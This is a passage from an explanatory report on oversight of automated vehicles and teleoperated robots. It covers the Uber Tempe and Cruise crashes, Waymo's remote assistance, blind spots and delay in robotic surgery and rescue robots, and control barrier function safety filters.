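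Volvo simulated what its system would have done in Tempe. Its engineers varied the pedestrian's walking speed and angle to create 20 versions of the crossing. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 versions because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

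The result is physically plausible. At 1.4 seconds the car was about 26 m away, and full braking could have stopped it in about 21 m, which left a little room for the brakes to take hold. The simulation therefore shows that an automatic limit could still have acted when a human had almost no time left to use the veto.

The simulation cannot show that the limit would have worked on the night. It used ideal sensors for Volvo's system, although perception was the weak point of Uber's system in the real crash, and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's pedestrian braking was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at almost that speed when the brakes would have come on. The system's stated maximum speed reduction for a pedestrian was 28 mph, which would slow a car from 43 mph to 15 mph, so the simulated results were better than the specification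 implies.

Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph. However, a closed track is easier than a city street because the testers know what the car will meet.

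The comparison is also between an idealised braking system and a supervisor who was looking at her phone. It doesn't show which would do better over thousands of trips, or how often the automatic brakes would stop the car for no reason. An attentive supervisor might have outperformed Volvo's system, since she could have started braking more than a second before it did.

Uber's arrangement removed both the warning and the automatic braking, which could also have worked together. A warning at 2.5 seconds would have left the supervisor about 1.3 seconds to look up and brake hard enough to stop short of the pedestrian. If she had failed, the automatic brakes would have come on.

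Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is weaker evidence because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid. It shows that they had corrected a known error, but not that the software would handle unfamiliar situations.

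### Why one supervisor was not enough

The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and attention tends to fade when a watcher rarely has to act. The agency also faulted Uber for failing to plan for complacency. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried a second person who recorded unusual events. Uber removed that person to run more cars and gave the recording task to the supervisor. Cameras filmed the supervisors, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

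Checking that footage could have revealed the phone use well before the crash. On the previous lap, the supervisor had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. At 45 mph, a car travels more than 500 m in that time.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager. The company also ended action suppression, allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision, and left Volvo's safety systems on. It reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, which action suppression had been meant to prevent. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that action suppression had been unnecessary at 45 mph. The lower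 speed also made the cars safer by reducing the braking distance from about 22 m to 7 m.

### San Francisco: the car that moved again

By October 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Contractors in Arizona could connect to a car, but nobody watched each car continuously. On 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. She survived with severe injuries.

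In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
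| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

Accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's own report that braking immediately when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. The second movement is easier to judge, since Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

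### When an automatic response starts from a false picture

The car moved again because its software was designed to pull over after less serious collisions, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. After a more serious frontal collision, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop. Engineers call the intended end point a "minimal risk condition", which is close to a safe state, although Koopman points out that the term guarantees only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk.

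Two errors led the software to choose the wrong response, according to Exponent's explanation in the filing by Cruise (2024) that made both investigations public. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, because the car blocked their view of the rest of her. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have allowed it to stay, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map made the software reject that position. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

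An automatic response depends on the machine's estimate of its surroundings. Here the software had lost track of the pedestrian and then moved the car as though nobody was there. One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, so they did not affect its decision to move. Faster processing would not have helped, because the car restarted only 0.05 seconds after it stopped.

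A safer rule would have kept the car stopped while that information was missing. Koopman argues that after a collision, the software should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, before the car moves. This would keep the car still in some cases where nobody was in danger, but blocking traffic for a few minutes is much less harmful than dragging someone.

A much cruder automatic limit ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body made the wheels turn at different rates, and the software stopped the car once the difference was large enough. It did not need to identify a person. Without that limit, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). The limit still responded late, because it could detect only the mechanical effects of an injury already taking place.

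### What Cruise's remote staff saw

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent the Arizona centre a three-second video of the collision. According to a Cruise employee's notes from the company's internal review, one remote worker saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". These accounts are secondhand, because Quinn Emanuel did not manage to interview either worker.

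The remote staff had at most a few seconds to intervene. They connected up to 5 seconds after impact, apparently with slightly delayed pictures, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. In that time they would have had to understand an unfamiliar scene, realise someone was under the car, and send a stop command. The published timeline gives no sign that they tried. They were more useful once the car had stopped. Emergency responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask the staff to keep it in place.

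An approval gate would have suited this situation much better than an interruption. If the car had stayed still until a person approved its next movement, the staff would have connected about three seconds after it stopped and had evidence that it had hit a pedestrian. Koopman recommends such a brief wait after any detected collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging.

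The gate would still have depended on the approver's judgement. Cruise initially classed the crash as minor because, according to Quinn Emanuel, its remote assistance team had described it as a "minor collision". Koopman notes that nobody has explained why the team described it that way even though it seems to have known that a pedestrian was hurt. Someone under pressure to clear the road might have approved the pull-over. A sensible gate would therefore require the remote worker to check the cameras around the car for anyone nearby or underneath before allowing it to move.

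Cruise also had a commercial reason not to make its cars wait. Its stranded cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency services, which drew heavy criticism. Koopman suggests that this may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly. He also thinks the company removed its safety drivers too early.

### What remote staff do in 2026

Robotaxi companies now generally describe this work as remote assistance, meaning staff advise a car that continues to drive itself. It differs from teleoperation, in which a person steers from a distance. In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office asked how often staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have and how long the connection delays are.

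Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, replied in a letter that its remote staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports. As a narrow exception, some US staff can prompt a stationary car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane, though Waymo had used this only in training. Particle News' summary of the letter, *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, adds that agents advise only when the car requests help, that the car can reject their advice, and that agents do not passively watch live video.

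On that account, a Waymo agent can influence only decisions that the software has already flagged as difficult, and so lacks the veto that the Tempe supervisor had. If the software makes a mistake without detecting any difficulty, nobody is watching who could object.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026. That would mean one agent for every 14 cars in a fleet of 1,000, or one for every 43 in a fleet of 3,000. Neither ratio would let a person watch every car closely, but the agents' job is to answer requests, so the frequency of requests is a better measure of their workload than the number of cars per agent. If 3,000 cars each asked for help once an hour and each answer took a minute, an average of 50 of the 70 agents would be busy. But if a road closure or a software problem led many cars to ask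 at once, some would have to wait in traffic.

Connection delays are shorter than human reaction times. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If a command takes as long to reach the car as the picture took to reach the centre, the round trip takes about 0.3 seconds for US centres and 0.5 seconds for those abroad. The table applies those delays to a car travelling at 25 mph, with the same one-second human reaction time as before.

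| Location of remote worker | Distance travelled during connection delays | Distance including a one-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 m | 14.5 m |
| Abroad | 5.6 m | 16.8 m |

Braking would add several more metres. The figures are medians, so half of all transmissions take longer, and a safety case would need figures for the slowest ones. For staff who are not already watching, connection time matters far more than transmission time. Cruise's staff connected within 5 seconds, and a car at 25 mph would travel about 56 m in that time.

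Some services have kept a person in the car, such as the safety monitor in the passenger seat of Tesla's first Austin robotaxis. The monitor can see the road directly and has no connection delay, but the passenger seat has no steering wheel, so they are better placed to interrupt a movement than to take over. A person in the car may still not pay attention, as the Tempe crash showed.

### Are remote staff part of the safety system?

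Waymo argues that the car must be safe without help from remote staff. Its software must detect hazards and brake, while remote staff help with ambiguous situations. If that division holds, a slow connection or a busy agent might delay a journey but should not cause a collision. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, coordinates with emergency responders and manages what happens after a collision. All of Waymo's remote agents must hold driving licences and pass background and drug checks.

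Markey disputes the industry's account of how little its cars depend on people. When he announced his inquiry's findings, he called on companies to be "honest about their technology's reliance on human help", according to his office. The inquiry's report argues that a fully driverless car needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup at the wheel. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports his concern that overseas staff could create national security and privacy risks. Waymo's safety chief had told a Senate hearing that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines.

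The concern about overseas staff is partly separate from the question of dangerous movements. Moving every agent to the United States would shorten the signal's round trip by about 0.2 seconds, but it would not help a car that failed to request advice. Koopman's more fundamental criticism is that the software has to detect when it needs help, and Cruise's software failed to do so when a person's advice would have been most useful.

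Waymo's case is strongest for emergencies that develop while the car is moving. In Tempe, the software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had sent a request to a remote agent at that point, a 0.3-second round trip and a one-second reaction would have taken 1.3 seconds, longer than the time available. Only the car or someone already watching the road could have acted in time. The case is weaker once a car has stopped after a collision, because it can usually wait safely. A remote worker with the power to refuse the car's next movement would then be part of the safety system, regardless of what the company called the job.

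## The surgical and the remote-controlled robot: working through a camera

Unlike a self-driving car, a surgical robot is normally controlled by a person throughout. The surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and moves two hand controls, and instruments inside the patient's body copy those movements. The surgeon can stop an instrument by holding its control still. Inattention is therefore less of a risk than it was for Uber's supervisor in Tempe, but the surgeon has to judge each movement from a camera image. People who drive robots through collapsed buildings have the same difficulty.

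### What the surgeon sees at the console

Surgeons have used the da Vinci robot, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical, in more than 17 million procedures, as Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026) note in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*. Its camera, an endoscope, enters through a small incision and gives the surgeon a magnified three-dimensional picture of the instrument tips. Magnification helps with fine work but leaves less of the body in the frame. Most of each instrument's shaft is outside the picture, as are the robot's arms, which move above the patient as the tips move inside.

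A console can operate only two arms at a time. The third instrument mostly holds tissue out of the way and otherwise stays frozen, as Caccianiga, Sharon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open-Source Multi-Viewpoint Surgical Telerobotics*. If the surgeon moves the camera, this parked instrument can go out of view. A tool in active use can also leave the view. According to *Human-Machine Interaction Methods for Minimally Invasive Surgical Robotic Arms*, staff then cannot tell exactly where in the body the tool is. Choosing the incisions carefully reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it, because the arms can usually reach further than the operation requires.

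A surgeon holding an ordinary instrument might feel it press against an organ, but most robotic consoles do not transmit that sensation. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) names the da Vinci 5, released in 2024, as the exception. On other models, an instrument could press on the bowel outside the camera's view without giving the surgeon any sign of it.

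### Injuries and collisions outside the picture

Mechanical injuries to the bowel mostly happen outside the surgeon's field of view, according to *Gastrointestinal Complications of Laparoscopic/Robot-Assisted Urologic Surgery and a Review of the Literature*. The review recommends inserting every instrument under direct view, removing any not in use, and keeping the robot's fourth arm in a secure and visible place. These precautions depend on the surgical team remembering them.

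The surgeon may learn of an injury too late for a veto to help. Keenan and colleagues warn that working at a distance from the patient may delay the recognition of bleeding or a perforated organ. One of the lawsuits they list followed a robotic hysterectomy in which a bowel perforation went undetected and the patient died of sepsis. The patient's side won about $5 million. It is unclear from the case summary whether the perforation happened outside the camera's view.

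Collisions between the arms are fairly common, though they seldom seem to hurt anyone. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* recorded collisions in 23 of 295 operations (7.8%) with the Senhance robot, most of them at one of the two hospitals involved. *Utility guideline and considerations for the novel Hugo™ RAS (robotic-assisted surgery) system* describes the first operations with another robot, in which bedside staff corrected minor collisions by changing the tilt of the arms and the device injured no patients. *Time-series and thematic analyses of clinical utilities and operational issues* found in a review of early da Vinci studies that collisions are more likely in small patients because the incisions sit closer together.

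### The bedside assistant as a second pair of eyes

A bedside assistant still has to stand next to the patient to swap instruments, clip blood vessels, remove fluid and, in an emergency, help detach the robot so the team can reach the patient directly. The assistant can see the robot's arms, which the surgeon cannot, and can call a halt.

*Teaching and learning robotic surgery at the dual console*, a study based on video recordings, describes such a warning. A trainee surgeon was stitching with two instruments and let the left one press against a third, parked close by, for a couple of seconds. The lead surgeon, who had left the console to assist at the bedside, said "careful with the third arm". The trainee ended the collision, moved the parked instrument higher and carried on stitching. The parked instrument was in the operating area, so she may well have had it in view while concentrating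 on the needle. A second observer can therefore make up for divided attention as well as a blind spot.

This veto is slower than a stop button, because the assistant has to notice the problem and speak, and the surgeon has to hear the warning, understand it and stop. The collision above had already lasted a couple of seconds. The person who gave that warning was the senior of the two, but *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in the Era of Robotics* describes assistants as often junior, wedged awkwardly between the robot's arms and working without the full operative view. A junior assistant may hesitate to interrupt a senior surgeon, especially one with a better view.

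The assistant usually has a worse view than the surgeon. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is high-quality robotic surgery a solo performance by the console surgeon?* that the assistant generally works from a flat monitor and has to infer depth from cues such as overlapping tissue. The surgeon's view also depends partly on the assistant. Because the robot's camera magnifies so strongly, bleeding obscures the picture sooner than in conventional keyhole surgery, and the assistant has to clear the blood without injuring nearby tissue. The assistant's instruments can also collide with the robot's arms. *A development of assistant surgical robot system based on surgical-operation-by-wire and hands-on-throttle-and-stick* (2016) attributes most of these collisions to miscommunication.

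People watching an operation also may not have the authority to stop it. In 2015, Stephen Pettitt died after robotic heart valve surgery in Newcastle, England. Two expert observers, there to advise because the procedure was new, left partway through. BBC's *Newcastle robot surgery inquest* reports that they could not have intervened even if they had stayed, because they were not registered to practise medicine in the UK. The coroner concluded that Pettitt died of surgical complications, in part because the team had used a robot. The inquest also heard that the surgeon had received no one-to-one training on the da Vinci robot.

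### What adverse-event reports can count

The main public record of such incidents is MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed the first 14 years of MAUDE's robotic surgery reports. The newest large analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), covers only the da Vinci.

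| | 2000 to 2013 | January 2015 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated operations | 1.75 million | 15.9 million |
| Reports | 10,624 | 66,651 |
| Reports per 100,000 operations | 609 | 420 |
| Injuries per 100,000 operations | 80 | 55 |
| Deaths per 100,000 operations | 8.3 | 3.1 |

The newer rates are lower, but this does not show that robotic surgery became safer. Reporting practices changed, and the earlier estimate counted only US operations. The newer total averages 1.5 million operations a year, close to the worldwide volume. If incidents abroad are less likely to reach a US database, the newer rates are too low.

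Neither analysis counts how many injuries involved something out of view. Hsieh and Huang sort events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and then sort the malfunctions by type. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot*, which used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, was limited to the database's own labels (death, injury, malfunction, other and not provided), which don't record what the surgeon could see.

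Alemzadeh and colleagues came closest when they reviewed 410 injury reports by hand. They attributed 62% to device malfunctions and 7.1% to mistakes by the surgeon or staff, while 18.8% gave no cause. If every report in the last two groups involved an instrument out of view, such cases would make up about a quarter of the total. That is a generous guess, but the true share could be higher because malfunctions can also cause injuries out of the camera's view.

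The database also misses many incidents. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that malfunctions were reported about a sixth as often per operation as in studies by individual hospitals. A more recent comparison shows a similar gap. UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) states that 2.45% of the 1.84 million operations in the manufacturer's 2022 data triggered a system alert, whereas Hsieh and Huang's reports amount to about 0.42% of operations. Many alerts are presumably too minor to report, so missing reports can't explain the whole difference.

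Injuries outside the camera's view are probably among the hardest to record in the database. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the earlier reports, and Alemzadeh and colleagues caution that events without a device fault are less likely to appear. If an instrument tears the bowel while working as designed, there is no device fault to report. If the damage is discovered only days later, as an infection, perhaps nobody will connect it with a particular movement.

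The robot has automatic stops, but they mainly protect against its own faults. When the da Vinci detects a problem it cannot correct, it enters a safety state, and the team must restart it or continue without it. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 536 reports of such system errors, and in 62% of them the surgeons switched to another technique. They did the same in 53% of the 275 reports of lost or blurred video. Everyone in the room can see when the video fails, but the team gets no warning of a blind spot.

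### The keyhole problem

Researchers who study rescue robots call this limited awareness the keyhole effect, because the operator must understand a whole space as if through a keyhole. Rescue workers sent small robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001, and this shaped much of the later research. *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination* (2005) describes a simulated search based on that response and reports that practitioners often compared the robot's view to looking through a "soda straw".

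Besides being narrow, the camera's view is flat, which makes distance hard to judge. An opening 1 m wide and 4 m away looks as wide on screen as one 50 cm wide and 2 m away. A camera a few inches above the ground makes this harder, since people are used to seeing rooms from standing height. Operators also lose track of the robot's body, which the camera rarely shows. *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation* (Butler, 2008) describes how hard it is for operators to tell whether the robot will fit through an opening.

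A camera that turns independently may point left while the robot faces ahead. Pushing the joystick forward then moves the robot towards something the operator isn't looking at.

The three-dimensional picture gives the console surgeon better depth perception than the operator of a remote-controlled robot, but the surgeon has the same narrow view and the same uncertainty about the robot's own body. Surgeons rely on the bedside assistant for part of what they cannot see, and research on rescue robots has likewise suggested giving each robot two operators instead of one.

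### Driving a robot through a maze

One experiment measured how often people hit things when they see only through a robot's cameras. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence*, Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues (2026) had 17 people wear virtual reality headsets and guide a four-legged robot through a real maze. The maze measured 4.2 by 9 m, with foam walls and openings 1.2 m wide. Participants had to finish quickly, avoid the walls and photograph five to seven circles mounted on them. The robot could move at up to 0.5 m/s.

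The robot carried two cameras, and participants could switch between them but see through only one at a time. A fixed camera low on the robot's head always faced the same way as its body, while a second camera above its back could pan and tilt.

Participants drove either with joysticks or by walking on a treadmill that lets a person walk in any direction, and they aimed the movable camera either with a joystick or by turning their heads. Everyone tried all four combinations three times each, in a varied order, for a total of 204 runs. A motion-tracking system logged every contact with a wall. The figures below are averages per run, estimated with statistical models that adjust for practice and differences between the mazes.

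| Driving | Camera control | Wall contacts | Time touching walls | Time to finish | Camera switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | Head | 2.79 | 11.6 s | 178 s | 1.6 |
| Treadmill | Head | 4.96 | 14.2 s | 214 s | 1.9 |
| Treadmill | Joystick | 5.13 | 23.9 s | 282 s | 7.5 |
| Joystick | Joystick | 6.05 | 19.5 s | 258 s | 6.4 |

Driving with a joystick and aiming the camera with head movements led to 54% fewer wall contacts than using joysticks for both tasks. Participants also finished about 80 seconds sooner, so slower driving does not explain the difference. This combination had significantly fewer contacts than each of the others, which did not differ reliably from one another.

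Part of the advantage may come from the joystick setup. Participants who used joysticks for both tasks had to press a button to switch between driving the robot and aiming the camera. Separate controls might have worked better. On the treadmill, where this conflict did not arise, head-guided viewing hardly changed the number of contacts (4.96 against 5.13), though it shortened them.

Participants photographed about 99% or more of the circles in every condition. They could find the circles but still did not know exactly where the robot's body was. Similarly, a surgeon can place a stitch accurately while the shaft of an instrument presses on something outside the camera's view.

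They could also stop the robot at any time. The median round trip for a driving command was 9 milliseconds, so the control link rarely caused a late stop. But the researchers did not measure how long the video took to reach the headset, and a delayed picture may have caused some of the contacts. A second experimenter watched the robot directly and intervened if a contact threatened to damage it. The robot's own safety routine responded to signs of instability, such as excessive tilt, but did not prevent it from hitting the walls. Zaman and colleagues conclude that robots working in less controlled spaces would need help such as collision avoidance.

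### Do more cameras help?

The maze experiment gives only limited support for adding a second camera to cover a blind spot. Participants who aimed the movable camera by joystick used both views in more than 90% of runs. Those who aimed it with their heads mostly kept to that camera, using both views in 25% of runs when they drove by joystick and 17% when they drove by treadmill. Participants therefore made little use of the second view with the combination of controls that led to the fewest wall contacts.

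Every switch takes attention away from driving, because the operator has to work out what the new picture shows and how it relates to the robot's body. Runs with more switches also had more wall contacts. The switching may have caused the contacts, but participants who were already in trouble may have switched views to find out what was wrong. Everyone had two cameras, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done with only one.

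In surgery, a second camera also takes up space that an instrument could use. Caccianiga and colleagues built a version of the da Vinci with two endoscopes, mounting the extra one in place of the third instrument arm. They argue that another angle would reduce blind spots, particularly deep in the pelvis, and let a second surgeon work from a separate viewpoint. They have not yet published results from surgeons using it. Both cameras would still be inside the body, where blood could cover both lenses, and neither would show the arms colliding above the patient.

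Designers can also combine information into one view instead of adding more views. *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) describes a single display that combines the video, a map and the robot's position. The operator can then see where the robot's body is relative to nearby walls even when the camera points elsewhere, but won't see obstacles missing from the map. Software can also track the distances between moving parts without anyone watching them. *Neural Minimum-Distance Estimation for Collision-Aware Operation of Multi-Arm Laparoscopy Surgical Robots* (2026) presents a way to estimate how close a surgical robot's arms are to each other, which is the kind of measurement a safety filter needs.

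### What delay costs

Even a perfect view is less useful if it arrives late. Most robotic surgery avoids this problem because a cable links the console to arms in the same operating room. In long-distance surgery and other teleoperation, the operator's command has to travel to the robot and the picture back to the operator, who therefore always sees the result of an earlier movement.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people steer a simulated wheeled robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, participants drove more slowly and still strayed further from the route. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds,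 which suggests that participants were working harder before their driving got measurably worse.

With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect at shorter delays. Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay, because speed and brain activity stopped changing significantly beyond it. That is a questionable safety limit, because people seem to have run out of ways to compensate by that point, and their accuracy had begun to suffer well before it. Waymo's median round-trip delay of about 300 milliseconds for its US centres would be long enough to matter if its remote staff steered the cars.

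Studies of surgery do not agree on an acceptable delay either. According to Zhang and colleagues, some surgeons consider delays below 200 milliseconds acceptable, but experiments show that delays of 50 to 135 milliseconds can hinder performance. Another study they cite found significantly slower work and more errors above 300 milliseconds. The acceptable delay probably depends on the task, since cutting beside an artery leaves less room for error than moving a practice peg.

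Making the robot's movements smaller than the surgeon's can limit the harm. Suppose an instrument tip moves at 20 mm per second and the signal's round trip takes 0.3 seconds. The tip travels 6 mm before the surgeon sees it start to move, and 26 mm if the surgeon needs another second to react and stop. Halving the scale of movement reduces these distances to 3 mm and 13 mm, even if the surgeon reacts no faster. Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* that the best scale for a given delay differs between users, so a single setting will not suit everyone.

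If the connection fails completely, the surgeon cannot stop the robot because it cannot receive the command. Zhang and colleagues note that remote surgical systems typically respond by stopping automatically or entering another fail-safe mode. The arms then stay still, but an instrument may be gripping tissue or holding a needle halfway through a stitch. Somebody at the bedside has to decide whether it is safe to leave the instrument there, and free the patient if it is not.

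## Remote control with software that blocks collisions

A slow or failed connection weakens the operator's ability to stop a dangerous movement, but a limit that runs on the robot keeps working. One such limit is a safety filter, which changes the operator's command only if the robot would otherwise get too close to an obstacle. Unlike a protective stop, which ends the movement, a filter usually lets the operator keep steering and returns full control once the robot is clear.

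### From command to movement

The operator first sends a command, such as a joystick position or the movement of a hand-held controller. The software turns it into a speed for the robot or for each of its joints.

The software then uses depth cameras or laser scanners to estimate how far each part of the robot is from nearby obstacles. Many systems treat the robot and the obstacles as simple shapes, such as spheres and capsules, because the distances between such shapes are quick to calculate.

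Next, the software checks how the command would change each distance. If the robot would stay within its limits, the command passes unchanged. If not, the filter looks for the permitted command that differs least from the operator's:

minimise ‖u − u_operator‖², over all commands u that keep the robot within its limits

Here u is a list of speeds, one for each joint or direction, and the expression adds up the squared differences between the two lists. The corrected command often keeps much of what the operator wanted. If an arm is moving diagonally towards a wall, for example, the filter can slow its approach without slowing its movement along the wall.

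The software repeats the calculation many times a second. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter for a humanoid robot that a person directs through a headset. Filtering and sending a command took less than 6 milliseconds on average and 22 milliseconds at most. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel about 2 cm in 22 milliseconds, compared with 1 m during a person's one-second reaction.

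### The control barrier function

Engineers often write the limits as a control barrier function, h(x), which assigns a number to each state x of the robot, such as its position. The number is at least 0 where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. For collisions, h can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a safety margin, as it is for Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. The filter then enforces one rule:

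dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The rule is that h may shrink no faster than αh. Halving h halves the maximum approach speed, and once h reaches 0 the robot may not move any closer. The robot may move away at any speed, because that increases h.

Suppose a robot can move only straight towards a wall or away from it, with a margin of 0.1 m and α set to 2 per second. If d is the distance to the wall, then h = d − 0.1 and the maximum approach speed is 2(d − 0.1). At 0.6 m from the wall, the maximum is 1.0 m/s, so a command of 0.8 m/s passes unchanged. At 0.2 m, the maximum is 0.2 m/s, so the filter reduces the same command to 0.2 m/s.

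An operator who kept the joystick at 0.8 m/s would notice no change until the robot was 0.5 m from the wall. From there, the robot's distance to the 0.1 m margin would halve about every 0.35 seconds, so it would keep slowing as it approached the margin and would not cross it.

The robot must also be able to brake as hard as the rule requires. In this example the hardest braking is 1.6 m/s², at the moment the filter takes effect. If α were 10 per second, the operator could continue at 0.8 m/s until the robot was 0.18 m from the wall, but the robot would have to brake at 8 m/s². A robot that could brake at only 2 m/s² would need 0.16 m to stop and would end up 0.02 m from the wall, well inside the margin.

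In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) calculate in advance the combinations of position and speed from which the robot can still stay safe. Their filter allows only commands that leave the robot in one of those combinations.

### When the distance estimate is wrong

The guarantee applies to the estimated distance, which may differ from the real one. The table shows what happens in the wall example if the sensor overstates every distance by 0.15 m.

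| Real distance to the wall | Maximum approach speed with an accurate sensor | Maximum approach speed with the faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m (the margin) | 0 | 0.3 m/s |
| 0 (contact) | Not reached | 0.1 m/s |

If the operator keeps pushing forward, the robot crosses the margin at 0.3 m/s and hits the wall at 0.1 m/s. The filter applies its rule correctly throughout, because the sensor still gives a distance of 0.15 m at the moment of contact.

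A designer can compensate by widening the margin to 0.25 m. The robot would then stay at least 0.1 m from the wall even with this error. But when the sensor is accurate, the robot could not get closer than 0.25 m, which might put a shelf or a valve out of reach.

The designer also needs to know how large the error can get. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes a known bound on the error. In the analysis of *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), once the error passes a threshold, the guarantee covers only an enlarged set of positions, including some that the designer meant to rule out. In the wall example, the faulty sensor extends the set 5 cm into the wall.

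A safety margin does not help if the sensor misses the obstacle. *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses radar to measure how fast obstacles are approaching. With its settings, the radar must detect an obstacle approaching at 1.0 m/s while it is still more than 1.46 m away. The safety guarantee does not cover missed detections.

### Do filters prevent collisions in practice?

Chaubey and colleagues ran the largest of the recent user studies, with 66 participants. Each used a joystick to steer a small simulated robot around five rectangular obstacles to a series of goals, as quickly as possible. Everyone completed the task with and without the filter, in an order that varied between two groups. No collisions occurred with the filter on.

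Participants also finished faster with the filter. The researchers left collisions and the resulting delays out of the unassisted times, so time lost to crashes does not explain the difference. One participant described choosing a "more aggressive (and shorter) route" when the filter was on.

The lack of collisions in simulation was expected mathematically, because the simulated robot followed the same equations of motion that the filter used. In a more demanding test on a real arm, a user guided a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide, which left 6.5 mm on each side, or about 3.5 mm after allowing for position errors. The filter kept the peg clear of the walls, but the peg moved at no more than 0.05 m/s.

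Participants in the simulated task may also have come to rely on the filter. Those who started with it took longer when they later steered without it, while practising unassisted first made no difference to performance with the filter. A single short session is unlikely to have eroded anyone's skill, but participants may have practised a style of steering that works only when software prevents crashes.

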